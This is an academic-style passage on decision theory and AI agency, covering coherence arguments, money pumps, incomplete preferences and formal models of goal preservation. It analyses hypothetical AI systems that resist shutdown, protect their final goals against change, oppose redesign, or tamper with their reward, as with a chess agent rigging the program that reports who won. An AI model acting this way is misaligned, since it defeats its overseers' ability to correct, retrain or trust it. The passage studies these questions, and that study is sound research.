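John Broome turned this sort of redescription into a general problem in *Weighing Goods* (1991). *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou 2018) reconstructs the argument. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences seem to violate transitivity. Maurice explains that staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering would make him look like a coward, but that there is nothing cowardly about staying at home when he could have visited Rome. He therefore has four options, which he ranks consistently: home instead of Rome, then Rome, then mountaineering, then home instead of mountaineering.

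Maurice's explanation is fairly reasonable, and other cases are more convincing. Amartya Sen imagines a guest who would take a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but who politely takes the small apple when offered only the two apples. A theory of rationality shouldn't condemn good manners. But as Broome points out, the same kind of explanation can excuse any cycle, however silly, as with the scheduling agent's circular choices earlier.

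Broome considers two ways to stop this. The first is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. The second is to allow any distinction, but require people to be indifferent between outcomes that don't differ in such a way. Both depend on a judgement about which preferences are rational. A follower of Hume can't make that judgement, because she thinks any preference is acceptable if it is consistent with the person's others. Broome concludes that she must either accept that rationality permits any pattern of choices or stop being a Humean.

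Constitutivists about coherence face the same dilemma. If outcomes can be distinguished as finely as we like, no pattern of choices violates the axioms, so the coherence norm fails the error test. If we limit which differences between outcomes can count, agents can violate the norm, but it is no longer purely formal. For example, the scheduling agent's cycle over three weekdays is a mistake only if "Wednesday when the alternative was Monday" and "Wednesday when the alternative was Tuesday" count as the same outcome. Requiring the agent to treat them as the same restricts what it may care about, which a purely formal norm would not do.

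Humeans have tried to avoid both options by leaving the decision to the agent. James Dreier proposes asking Maurice whether he cares which alternative he turns down when he stays home. If he does, he should be able to say that he would rather have "home instead of Rome" than go mountaineering, even though nobody could offer him that choice. If he simply hadn't noticed the cycle, he is irrational. Mamou thinks this test is too crude. He describes Mauricette, who makes the same three choices because being in Rome when she could have stayed home makes her homesick. Her choices seem as reasonable as Maurice's, but nothing in her story suggests that she has the preference that Dreier's test requires. Mamou holds that decision theory assumes a description of the options that includes everything relevant to the agent, and that we need a separate theory of which descriptions are legitimate.

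I think this is the right approach for a defender of thin norms. It forbids no particular preference, and it counts Maurice as consistent but not someone who makes the same choices by oversight. But it requires a fact about what the agent cares about that isn't settled by what it chooses. We can ask Maurice what he cares about, but it is harder to know what would settle the question for software. There may be no such fact on an instrumentalist view of goals, where having goals just is behaving in a certain pattern.

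### Every policy maximises something

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, makes a more sweeping version of the point about machines in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). The theorem puts no limit on what can count as an outcome, and Levine gives whole trajectories, meaning complete sequences of states, observations and actions, as an example. Now take any policy, which is a rule that fixes what a system does after every possible history h of what it has seen and done. Define

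U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise,

and add up U over all the steps. The system scores 1 every time it acts, which is the highest possible score, so it perfectly maximises U. (If its actions can affect how long it keeps running, we also have to set U to 0 for every step after a departure from the policy. Otherwise a system might do better by giving up one point now to survive and collect more later.) For a single observed history we need even less. As AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out, the utility function can simply rate that history above all others.

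Shah's examples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always chooses the action whose name begins with "A". Each maximises its own U, though neither seems to be pursuing a goal. The scheduling agent can move the staff meeting from Tuesday to Monday, then to Wednesday, then back to Tuesday, and repeat this forever, with every move getting the highest possible score under U. Probabilities don't help much. Shah notes that in a world without chance, most of the axioms don't apply, and the only remaining requirement is that the ranking of histories be transitive. We can always meet that requirement by ranking what the agent did above what it didn't do. He concludes that describing a system as an expected-utility maximiser is a "vacuous constraint" unless we know something more about it.

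Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, disagrees with Shah about what follows. She argues that coherence constrains an agent's behaviour together with its actual preferences and beliefs, not its behaviour alone. Two agents could move the staff meeting round the same circle, where one just wants to make those moves and the other wants to reduce idle hours but creates new ones with every move. Their behaviour is identical, and so is the U we would write down for it, but only the second agent is acting against its own preferences. Shah's construction shows that we can't tell from behaviour alone whether a system is coherent. It would show that every system is coherent only if a system's preferences were nothing more than its behaviour. So Grace's reply works, but like Dreier's and Mamou's, it needs a fact about what the agent cares about that its choices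 don't settle.

### Counting only states of the world

Another reply is to let utility depend only on states of the world, meaning snapshots of how things are at a particular time. The function U is then unavailable, because it rewards the moves themselves. If each move shows a strict preference for the new day, Monday must have a higher utility than Tuesday, Tuesday than Wednesday, and Wednesday than Monday, and no three numbers can do that. (The preference does have to be strict. If the days were equally good, going round in circles would be as good as anything else.)

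This restriction assumes that how a result comes about doesn't matter, which is often false. Suppose the office wants the agent to get people's consent before it moves their appointments. The calendar can end up the same whether the agent asked everyone or nobody, so a utility function that looks only at the calendar can't distinguish the two cases. The state could include a record of who agreed, but if we may include any record we like, a state can contain a complete log of the past, and a function of states can then do everything that a function of histories can. Someone still has to decide which records belong in the state. Shah similarly objects that utility functions over snapshots can't capture everything we are interested in, and that we have no reason to assume an AI system will have one.

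The way developers train AI systems might provide such a reason. Levine notes that they train agents mainly with reinforcement learning, which explicitly encodes an objective by scoring an agent's actions with a numerical reward. If the reward depends on idle hours at the end of the week, an agent that keeps moving the staff meeting will score badly, and training will tend to remove the habit. Levine adds that a trained agent often doesn't adopt the reward function as its own goal, especially in situations unlike those in training. Even when training does produce an agent that cares only about results, it does so because of what the developers chose to reward. A different reward could produce a system that cares about asking first and is equally an agent.

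### Asking for a simple goal

The function U is also useless for prediction, since we have to know the whole policy before we can write U down. If the scheduling agent makes ten choices in a row among three days, there are 29,524 different points at which it might have to choose, and U may need a separate entry for each. "Minimise idle hours" is only three words long, and we can use it to predict choices we haven't seen. This suggests that we should call a system an expected-utility maximiser only if a simple utility function predicts what it does. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but claims that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Simplicity is a natural candidate for that connection. Shah himself expects a system with an explicit utility function to be goal-directed most of the time,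 because a function has to be fairly simple to be written down inside a system.

Simplicity alone isn't enough, however. "One point for each twitch" is a very simple utility function, and it predicts the twitching robot's behaviour perfectly. But it seems to do no better than the plain statement that the robot twitches. A utility function should do better than a description of the behaviour that mentions no goals.

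*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* makes this comparison precise. We can generate a policy by picking one at random, or by picking a reward function at random and then finding a policy that is nearly optimal for it. A policy is goal-directed to the extent that the second method is more likely than the first to produce it. A stricter version uses only sparse reward functions, which attach significant reward to only some states or transitions.

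Suppose the scheduling agent chooses each evening which of three days the meeting should be on next, and it may leave the meeting where it is. With three options from each day, it has 27 possible policies. A sparse reward function gives a point for every evening that the meeting is on one particular day, so the best policy is to move the meeting there at once and leave it. If we choose the rewarded day at random, each of the three policies of this kind is best with probability 1/3, compared with a probability of 1/27 that we would pick it if we chose a policy at random. Its score is the ratio of the two, which is 9. A policy that cycles through the three days is never the best, so its score is 0.

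This is the verdict we wanted, but it depends on attaching rewards to days. If we instead give a point for each of the three moves round the circle, going round the circle is the best policy. The paper's definition allows rewards on states or on transitions between them, so it doesn't settle which to use. Simplicity also depends on our choice of starting vocabulary.

The paper's experiments show that the measure detects a real difference between policies in small problems. The researchers generated 10,000 random environments with ten states and four actions, found the best policy for half of them, assigned random policies to the rest, and trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart. The most useful feature was how often a policy chose an action that left the agent in the same state, which goal-directed policies did less. This feature helps in random environments but would be a poor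 definition of goal-directedness, because an agent that keeps moving the staff meeting through the same cycle of times also never stays in the same state.

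## Exploitation arguments: what an incoherent agent stands to lose

The representation theorems give an agent no reason to accept their axioms, so defenders of coherence often point to what can happen to agents that violate the axioms. An exploitation argument describes a series of choices that would leave such an agent worse off by its own preferences. In the standard example, a money pump, the agent makes a series of trades that each look acceptable to it and ends up with less than it could have had. Money pumps are a strong argument against cyclic preferences but a much weaker one against incomplete preferences, and the case for the other axioms depends on completeness.

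### Paying to go round in a circle

Suppose the tenants in the scheduling agent's building trade meeting-room slots, and the agent has $300 to spend on swaps. It prefers Monday to Tuesday, Tuesday to Wednesday and Wednesday to Monday, and it would pay $2 for each swap to a slot it prefers. It starts with Tuesday. The agent pays a tenant $2 to swap Tuesday for Monday, another $2 to swap Monday for Wednesday, and another $2 to swap Wednesday for Tuesday. It then has its original slot and $6 less. After 50 rounds it has no money left.

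More generally, we can write down the most the agent would pay for each swap, using a negative number if it would have to be paid to accept. If these amounts add up to more than zero around some closed loop of swaps, a trader can profit by taking the agent through those swaps.

This agent is short-sighted, though. Suppose instead that it knows all three offers in advance, and knows that the tenant will leave as soon as it refuses one. It can foresee that if it held Wednesday, it would pay to get Tuesday. Accepting Wednesday when it holds Monday would therefore leave it with Tuesday at a total cost of $6, and it would rather keep Monday. So it buys Monday and stops. Nobody has exploited it, because it has paid $2 for a slot it prefers to the one it had.

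A cleverer tenant can still make money from it. The agent starts with no slot, and the tenant offers it Monday for $2. If it refuses, it can have Tuesday free, and if it refuses that too, it can choose between Monday and Wednesday, both free. The agent again reasons backwards. At the last step it would choose Wednesday over Monday, so at the step before it would take Tuesday, which it prefers to Wednesday. So the opening offer is effectively a choice between Monday for $2 and Tuesday free, and the agent pays for Monday. It has spent $2 on a slot it could have had free by refusing twice. Its predictions about its own choices were all correct, so the fault is in how it ranks the days.

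Both pumps assume that the agent doesn't care how it came to hold a slot. Grace gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveller ends up back where she started, with less money, but the airline hasn't exploited her, because she wanted the trip. As with Maurice's holiday, we need to know what the agent cares about before we can say it has lost anything.

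### Trading down through a gap

A small improvement to one of two options can show whether an agent is indifferent between them or has incomplete preferences. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, describe Patricia, who could become an artist or a banker and finds neither life better overall. If she were indifferent, an extra $1,000 in salary for one career would make her prefer it. It doesn't, so her preferences are incomplete.

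Suppose the scheduling agent is in the same position about the staff meeting. The sales team can come on Monday and the engineers on Thursday, and nobody has told the agent how to weigh one team against the other. Let A be Monday, A+ be Monday with a free lunch, and B be Thursday. The agent prefers A+ to A but can't compare B with either. It starts with A+. A tenant offers it B, and since it doesn't prefer A+ to B, it may accept. The tenant then offers it A in exchange for B, and it may accept again. If it makes both trades, it ends up with Monday without lunch, even though it prefers the A+ it started with.

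However, the agent's preferences don't require it to accept either swap. It could refuse one or both without giving up anything it prefers, whereas the cyclic agent could escape its pump only by turning down an option it preferred. An agent with a gap can pick arbitrarily when it has to choose, and its choice is then weak evidence of how it ranks the options. So having to pick something doesn't show that the agent must have a preference or be indifferent, as a defender of completeness might argue.

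AI training already involves forced choices of this kind. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) point out in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that people who rate a language model's answers usually have to choose one of a pair, even if they can't compare the two. They may then choose differently when they see the same pair again. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a system learning from these choices will model such people as less than fully rational, although their preferences may only be incomplete.

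### Building the other axioms on completeness

*Money-Pump Arguments*, a 2022 book by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, is the most thorough attempt to defend the axioms this way. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains, he starts with a money pump for completeness and then uses completeness to argue for transitivity, continuity and independence.

Transitivity shows why the order matters. Suppose an agent weakly prefers A to B and B to C, but doesn't weakly prefer A to C. If its preferences are complete, it must strictly prefer C to A, which gives a trader a loop to exploit. If they are incomplete, it may be unable to compare A with C, in which case there is no loop. Pumps like the one over three weekdays therefore show that an agent should not have cyclic strict preferences, which is less than the transitivity axiom requires.

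The Allais choices in the last section violate independence and can be turned into a money pump. R pays $1 million on tickets 1 to 11, S pays $5 million on tickets 2 to 11, and neither pays anything otherwise. Suppose someone holds R and pays a dollar to swap it for S. She then learns whether her ticket is one of the first eleven. If it isn't, she wins nothing, as she would have with R, and has lost a dollar. If it is, she has ten chances in eleven of $5 million, but like many people who choose P over Q, she would rather have $1 million for certain, so she pays another dollar to get it. Either way, she ends up with less than if she had kept R. If she foresaw the second swap, she would not pay for the first, so a trader would need a more elaborate series of offers to exploit her.

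There seems to be no true money pump for continuity. The philosopher Adam Bales describes the closest case. In his example, someone violates continuity because she prefers A to B and B to C, but won't exchange B for a gamble between A and C, however small the risk of C. If she would still prefer A to B when A costs a penny more, she will pay a penny to avoid a risk of C, whether that risk is one in ten or one in a billion. That may be foolish, but it isn't a sure loss, because she gets something she wants for her penny. Benavoli and colleagues even want AI systems to violate continuity. They propose that an instruction to shut down should outweigh any amount of success at the task.

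### Is there a coherence theorem?

AI safety researchers have often claimed that "coherence theorems" show that an agent must maximise expected utility or be open to exploitation. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that no such theorem exists. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage don't involve losses. Dutch book arguments show that someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money, but they don't constrain her preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest. It shows that a policy for acting on observations avoids being dominated (doing worse than some other policy in some circumstances and better in none) only if it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

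A commenter objected that theorems always have assumptions, and offered a small coherence theorem as a counterexample. The theorem assumes that for any two possible worlds, there is a definite amount an agent would pay to move from one to the other. It concludes that if nobody can profit by leading the agent round a loop of such moves, the agent's preferences contain no cycles. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it rules out only cycles, which is much less than establishing expected-utility maximisation. The commenter agreed that the theorem also assumes completeness, because it assigns a price to every pair of worlds. By the end they disagreed mainly about what to call a coherence theorem. Thornley's point about completeness still holds, because anyone who wants to use the theorems has to argue for that assumption.

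Thornley also answers Gustafsson's money pump for completeness. An agent with gaps can make it a rule never to take an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up Monday with lunch for Thursday, the scheduling agent would refuse to swap Thursday for Monday without lunch. It could still accept that swap if it had started with Thursday.

Thornley argues that the rule never forces an agent to act against its preferences, as long as the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose only B and C remain and the agent prefers B to C, but the rule forbids B because B is worse than some option X that the agent turned down earlier. By transitivity, C is also worse than X. Everything the agent could get by turning down X was therefore worse than X, and an agent that foresaw this would not have turned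 X down.

Sami Petersen (2023) developed this idea into a set of theorems in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. The theorems concern an agent that compares whole plans at the start, rejects any that is worse than another available plan, and carries out one of the rest. Petersen proves that such an agent can have incomplete preferences without being open to money pumps.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* reports that many decision theorists already reject completeness as a requirement of rationality. They require only that an agent's preferences be coherently extendible, meaning that we could fill in the gaps without contradicting any existing preference. The scheduling agent's lunch preferences meet this requirement, since we could rank Thursday above both Monday options, between them or below them. A preference cycle over three weekdays does not, because filling in gaps cannot remove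 the cycle.

### Missing a gain

In *Why Not Subagents*, John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that agents with gaps in their preferences have a different reason to complete them. In their example, John and David share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one. They agree that cheese is the worst topping and sausage the best. From best to worst, John ranks the others pepperoni, mushroom, anchovy, and David ranks them anchovy, pepperoni, mushroom. Together they prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they have no joint preference between anchovy and either of these. John will veto a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David will veto a swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

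Both can do better with a contract. John agrees to allow some swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David agrees to allow some from anchovy to pepperoni. They decide at random when each promise applies, with the odds set so that the two kinds of swap happen equally often, say on ten nights in a hundred. They then eat anchovy as often as before, but have pepperoni instead of mushroom on ten nights, which both prefer. Wentworth and Lorell generalise this to any agent that prefers one option to another and can't compare a third with either, as in the lunch example. They conclude that such an agent has an incentive to commit to more complete preferences, and will keep doing so until it has a utility function.

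This argument sets a higher standard than a money pump does. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* distinguishes systems that only avoid being pumped from systems that also take guaranteed gains. Without the contract, John and David could still refuse every bad trade, but they would not get the extra pepperoni.

Thornley replied that the missed gain comes from John and David's rule. They swap only for something they jointly prefer to what they have, and don't consider where a swap might lead. The table shows how three rules would work for the scheduling agent if it received the tenant's offers in either direction.

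| Rule | From Monday with lunch, to Thursday, to Monday without lunch | From Monday without lunch, to Thursday, to Monday with lunch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accept any swap that isn't for something worse | May lose the lunch | May or may not get the lunch |
| Swap only for something better | Keeps Monday with lunch | Keeps Monday without lunch |
| Compare whole plans and reject any that is worse than another | Monday with lunch, or Thursday | Thursday, or Monday with lunch |

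The agent that swaps only for something better can't lose a lunch it already has, but if it starts without one, it never gets one. An agent that compares whole plans avoids both problems and still has no preference between Monday and Thursday. Wentworth and Lorell describe their argument as informal and admit that it is odd for John and David to ignore the future when they trade but plan ahead when they sign the contract.

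Wentworth's later objection is harder to answer. In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, he argues that once a Petersen agent has picked a plan, it behaves as though its preferences were complete. Petersen replies that an agent offered A, A+ and B might choose B today and A+ tomorrow, so someone who took the first choice as evidence of a preference for B would predict the second one wrongly. This shows that the agent's preferences really are incomplete, but it doesn't remove Wentworth's practical worry about what the agent does while carrying out a plan.

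That worry matters because Thornley wants to use gaps to build AI systems that don't resist being switched off. A system with no preference between a shorter and a longer run would have no reason to interfere with its off switch. Wentworth fears that such a system might settle on a plan in which the switch gets pressed, or one in which it doesn't, and then act to ensure that outcome. Petersen agrees that immunity to money pumps isn't enough to prevent this, and says Thornley's proposal relies on further conditions.

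Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that such systems would perform badly. He discusses agents that other researchers trained to collect coins in small grid worlds and to have no preference between games of different lengths. An ideal agent of this kind is equally likely to choose a short game and a long one. If it could collect one coin in the short game and 100 in the long one, it would average 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent would choose the long game and collect 100. Thorstad notes that this loss has no upper limit, since we can put as many coins as we like in the long game. But the agent has lost nothing by its own preferences. Only whoever wanted the coins is worse off, so the designers have a reason to want complete preferences in their system, but the system has no reason to have them.

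### Apples and oranges

Even if nobody can exploit an agent with gaps in its preferences, it may have to give up a plausible principle about gambles. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, imagines a shopper who likes apples and oranges but has no settled rate of exchange between them. Let (4, −2) stand for gaining four apples and losing two oranges. She can't compare either (4, −2) or (−2, 4) with keeping what she has, (0, 0). If a coin toss decides which of the two she gets, she gains an apple and an orange on average, which she would like. But whichever way the coin lands, she gets something she doesn't prefer to what she had.

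Lederman's principle of Negative Dominance says that an agent should prefer one gamble to another only if it prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. The shopper would therefore have no preference for the coin toss. But independence, together with the assumption that she values gambles on a single fruit at their average, leads to the opposite conclusion:

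1. An equal chance of gaining or losing four apples is worth nothing to her, and so is an equal chance of gaining or losing four oranges. By independence, a gamble with a quarter chance each of (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4) is also worth nothing, so she is indifferent between it and (0, 0).
2. Now improve two of the outcomes. Replace (−4, 0) with (−4, 4), and (0, −4) with (4, −4). By independence, she prefers the new gamble to (0, 0).
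3. Of the four outcomes, (0, 4) and (−4, 4) both give her four oranges and differ only in apples, so an even chance of the two is as good as (−2, 4). Similarly, an even chance of (4, 0) and (4, −4) is as good as (4, −2).
4. By independence again, the new gamble is as good as an even chance of (−2, 4) and (4, −2). That is the original coin toss, so she must prefer the coin toss to (0, 0).

The shopper can't satisfy both Negative Dominance and independence. Lederman shows that the conflict also arises under weaker assumptions, including when the shopper can make some trades between the two fruits. Lederman also develops a consistent theory that keeps Negative Dominance and gives up independence.

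Tarsney and colleagues find a similar conflict when a choice affects two people. Suppose neither an artist's life nor a banker's is better than the other, even if the artist's life is slightly improved. Under the first policy, a coin toss determines which of two people becomes an artist and which becomes a banker. Under the second, both become artists with the slightly improved life if the coin lands heads, and both become bankers if it lands tails. The second policy gives each person a better prospect, yet none of its outcomes seems better than any outcome of the first. Tarsney and colleagues take this conflict as an argument against incomparable values, but think that someone who accepts incomparability should probably give up Negative Dominance.

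These results show that preference gaps disadvantage an agent, though not in a way that a trader could profit from. They also make it harder to maintain that an agent can drop completeness while keeping everything else that seems reasonable.

### Who is going to run the pump?

Bales thinks that even if all the money pumps worked, advanced AI systems might not satisfy the axioms, because the drawbacks of making a system immune to the pumps may outweigh the benefits. The usual argument for expecting these systems to satisfy the axioms is that developers will put enormous effort into making them competent, and that this effort will remove whatever makes them exploitable, since a system others can exploit is less competent.

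To run a money pump, somebody needs to know the agent's preferences, have something it wants and be willing to exploit the agent. People usually exploit one another through fraud, threats or superior knowledge, and an agent that satisfies every axiom is still vulnerable to all of these. Bales points out that many company boards decide by majority vote, although this can produce cycles. Suppose Alice ranks three proposals Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Boards vote this way under intense commercial pressure, so presumably the cycles rarely cost them much. This evidence is only suggestive, as Bales admits, but it shows that a successful organisation can remain exploitable in principle.

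Making a system coherent also takes effort that could go into something more useful, such as a better understanding of financial markets, and strictly maximising expected utility over a detailed description of the world takes too much computation. The system might also have reason to oppose the change. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is designing a successor without the cycle. The successor has to lack one of these preferences, so it might prefer A to C and spend resources to get A. The original system prefers C to A, so by its preferences the successor would be spending resources on the worse option. Bales concludes that advanced AI systems may well avoid exploitation only approximately, and mainly in situations they are likely to encounter.

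Consistent with this, Grace claims that incoherence creates pressure towards coherence, even if the agent never becomes coherent. An agent may change its own preferences when it notices that they are making it worse off, its makers may change them, or more coherent competitors may displace it. In her example, an assistant buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for a membership that can't be used in the mornings. If it wants its owner to have both money and a good membership, it has a reason to change how it weighs them.

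The pressure to change can also come from outside the agent. Grace imagines an assistant that consistently values red balls more on Tuesdays, which makes its preferences strange but not incoherent. If its owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and it then buys her one for $15 because it is Tuesday, together they have done worse than they could have, and she has a reason to change it. Grace says we don't know how strong such pressures are. They have evidently not been strong enough to make humans coherent, since many people still make the Allais choices after a long history of evolution and culture. Engineers can redesign software much faster than evolution redesigned us, so this comparison may not tell us much about AI.

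### From a loss to a norm

As they stand, exploitation arguments support only a conditional norm. If an agent cares about what it would lose, and will meet someone who can take it, the agent should get rid of the preferences that make this possible. The norm gives an agent no reason to change its preferences if it has no budget or is in a building where nobody swaps rooms, so the norm fails the scope test. It easily passes the error test, since an agent that loses its whole budget to a money pump is still an agent.

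A constitutivist could argue that vulnerability to the pump reveals a defect in an agent even if it never meets an exploiter. A bridge that would collapse under a lorry is a bad bridge even if no lorry ever crosses it. Similarly, an agent that would pay for a slot it could have had free may be a bad agent even if no tenant ever makes the offer. But we judge bridges this way because they are for carrying traffic. The constitutivist would have to show that getting what one prefers, across whatever choices might come up, is part of what agents are for. The argument also requires that every agent have something to lose, which is easier to accept because anything that pursues a goal can do better or worse at it.

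The hardest step is showing why an agent should answer for a whole series of choices and not just for each one. Each time the short-sighted agent swapped rooms, it got a slot that it preferred to the one it had, even after paying. Its loss appears only if we compare the end of the series with the beginning. Korsgaard's view that action requires a unified agent might provide a reason to judge the whole series, if the unity has to last through it, but a definition of agency that requires only goals and choices doesn't obviously provide one.

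If a constitutivist could establish all this, they would have a norm against following a plan that is worse, by one's own preferences, than another plan one could have followed. This norm is close to the familiar requirement to take the means to one's ends, and it would count against cyclic preferences. But it would not require expected-utility maximisation, because Petersen's agents satisfy it even though they have gaps in their preferences. To establish that stronger requirement, the constitutivist would need a separate argument that Patricia is less of an agent because she can't rank being an artist against being a banker.

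## Formal models of goal preservation under self-modification

Exploitation arguments concern whether an agent's preferences serve it badly, and they assume that the agent will keep those preferences unless they cause it losses. But an agent that can edit its own objective could change it for other reasons, or for none. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that capable agents would avoid changing their objectives, and several researchers have since formalized his argument. Their models show that an agent will protect its final goals if it foresees the consequences of changing them and judges those consequences by its current goals. An agent can plan and act without doing both, so goal preservation seems to depend on how an agent evaluates its future as well as on what it wants.

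### Omohundro's argument and Bostrom's exceptions

Omohundro argued that an agent with almost any long-term goal has a reason to preserve that goal. If the agent still has the goal next year, it will be working towards it then, but if its goal has changed, it probably won't. Judged by its present goal, the future in which it keeps that goal is therefore usually better. Omohundro called the resulting tendency a basic drive of advanced AI systems.

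Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls goal preservation "goal-content integrity". He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People file tax returns to save themselves trouble, but we wouldn't say they have a drive to do it. The reason to preserve goals is likewise instrumental, and it applies only to final goals, since an intelligent agent will constantly revise its subgoals as it learns more. Bostrom thinks software agents may care more about keeping their goals than about surviving. A program whose goal is to make paperclips loses little if an exact copy replaces it.

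He claims only that this reason applies to a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. He also lists four kinds of case in which an agent might deliberately change its final goals:

- Social signalling: other agents may refuse to make deals with an agent they can't trust. It could adopt keeping its commitments as a final goal and let them verify that it has done so.
- Social preferences: others may care what goals the agent has, which can give it a reason to satisfy or frustrate them.
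- Preferences about its own goals: the agent may want to become the kind of agent that compassion motivates.
- Storage costs: part of the agent's utility function may cover a situation that will almost never arise, and cost more to store than it is worth.

In most of these cases, the agent changes its goals because the change serves the goals it already has. Such changes are consistent with Omohundro's reasoning, under which an agent should do whatever best serves its present goals. That usually, but not always, means keeping them.

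### Hibbard's proof

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proved a version of Omohundro's claim. His agent follows a policy π, which looks at the history h of the agent's actions and observations and returns two things: the next action a′, and the policy π′ that the agent will use afterwards. If π′ is the same as π, the agent has left itself alone. The value of a policy is

v(π, h) = u(h) + γv(π′, ha′),

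where u is the agent's present utility function and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later utility count for less. The agent averages over the observations it might receive, and picks the action and next policy that together have the highest value.

Hibbard proves that this agent never replaces its policy. The agent would switch only to a policy with a strictly higher value, and that policy would have to do better after at least one possible observation. No policy can, because the original already picks the best available combination of action and next policy after every history. Hibbard concludes that the agent will not rewrite its utility function either.

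The proof assumes that γ is constant, that nothing in the environment can read or alter the agent's program, and that the agent changes its policy only for a strict gain. Hibbard defends the last assumption by asking why an agent would bother to modify itself for no improvement. That is reasonable, but it means an agent that is indifferent between keeping and dropping its goal will keep it, so what the proof establishes as goal preservation may be only inertia.

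The proof also seems to show that the agent would never improve its model of the world, since it would have to judge any new model by the predictions of the old one. Hibbard explains that the agent instead improves its predictions by looking back at what it has observed. His framework contains no comparable way of learning better goals. The agent's beliefs can therefore improve while its goals stay fixed, but this is a result of how the framework was designed, and someone who thought that agents could learn what is worth wanting would have designed it differently.

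### Three ways to score a change of goal

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) remove the assumption about strict gains. At each step, their agent chooses both an action in the world and the policy or utility function it will have at the next step. They let it make any modification at any time without penalty, and compare three ways it might score its options.

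Suppose a machine can make 10 paperclips an hour for ten hours. Its utility function gives it a point for each paperclip, up to 20 points an hour. It can also switch to a utility function that gives it 20 points every hour whatever happens. If it keeps its original utility function, it makes 100 paperclips. If it switches in the first hour, it finishes that hour's 10 and then stops, because it no longer has any reason to make more. The table shows how each agent would score the two options, without discounting.

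| Agent | Goal it uses to score later hours | How it predicts its later actions | Score for keeping the goal | Score for switching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have then | From its present policy | 100 | 200 |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | From its present policy | 100 | 100 |
| Realistic | Its present goal | From the policy it will have then | 100 | 10 |

In symbols, the realistic agent values an action at step t as the expectation of

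uₜ + γVₜ(πₜ₊₁),

where uₜ is its present utility function, πₜ₊₁ is the policy that the action installs, and Vₜ is the value of following that policy as measured by uₜ. The ignorant agent uses its present policy in place of πₜ₊₁. The hedonistic agent does the same, and also replaces uₜ with uₜ₊₁, both here and at every later step.

Everitt and colleagues prove that for every hedonistic agent, whatever its initial goal, it is optimal to switch to a goal that any outcome satisfies. The result still holds if the agent correctly predicts how it will behave afterwards. Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it set its utility function to 1. They warn that, in the worst case, such an agent would then care only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score.

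The ignorant agent cares about paperclips but assumes that changing its goal won't affect what it does, so it expects to go on making them after the switch. Everitt and colleagues prove that it is indifferent between modifying itself and not, provided that none of the available policies depends on past modifications, so it may switch by accident. If it followed Hibbard's rule and changed only for a strict gain, it would keep its goal forever without understanding why that mattered. Everitt and colleagues point out that Hibbard's proposition is also true of ignorant agents, so we can't use it to determine whether an agent is protecting its goal.

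The realistic agent keeps making paperclips. The theorem is that every policy it adopts will choose actions as good, by its original utility function, as those its first policy would have chosen. The proof proceeds step by step. If the agent installed a policy that would choose badly after some observation, its expected utility would fall, because it assigns every possible observation some probability. It therefore installs only a policy that will choose well after any observation, including when choosing the next policy. Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well, since the realistic value function measures exactly the performance they care about.

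The theorem assumes that the agent starts with an optimal policy and knows what its modifications will do. The result covers only situations that the agent reaches, and it concerns changes to the utility function, not to the information that the function uses. For example, a realistic chess agent would not set its utility to 1, but it might rig the program that reports who won.

The most important condition is that neither the agent's utility function nor its beliefs about what it will observe may depend on its modifications. This condition excludes most of Bostrom's exceptions. Signalling works only if others respond to the agent's goals, and an agent with preferences about its own goals has a utility function that depends on them. The exception for storage doesn't arise either, because storing goals takes no resources in this model. Without the condition, a realistic agent may well change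 its goals. Suppose a wire supplier would deliver more wire if the paperclip machine verifiably adopted keeping its contracts as a further final goal, and the machine could then make 150 paperclips instead of 100. The change is better by the machine's present goal, so the machine makes it.

Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only that the agent's behaviour stays the same, not its goal. If the machine always packs its paperclips in boxes of ten, it could start counting full boxes instead of paperclips without changing its behaviour. Everitt and colleagues consider this freedom an advantage, because some of these changes might save computing time. They also note that any policy is optimal for a utility function that rewards following it. Shah used the same construction to argue that expected-utility maximisation is a vacuous constraint. So we can describe any change in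 an agent's behaviour as a change in its goals.

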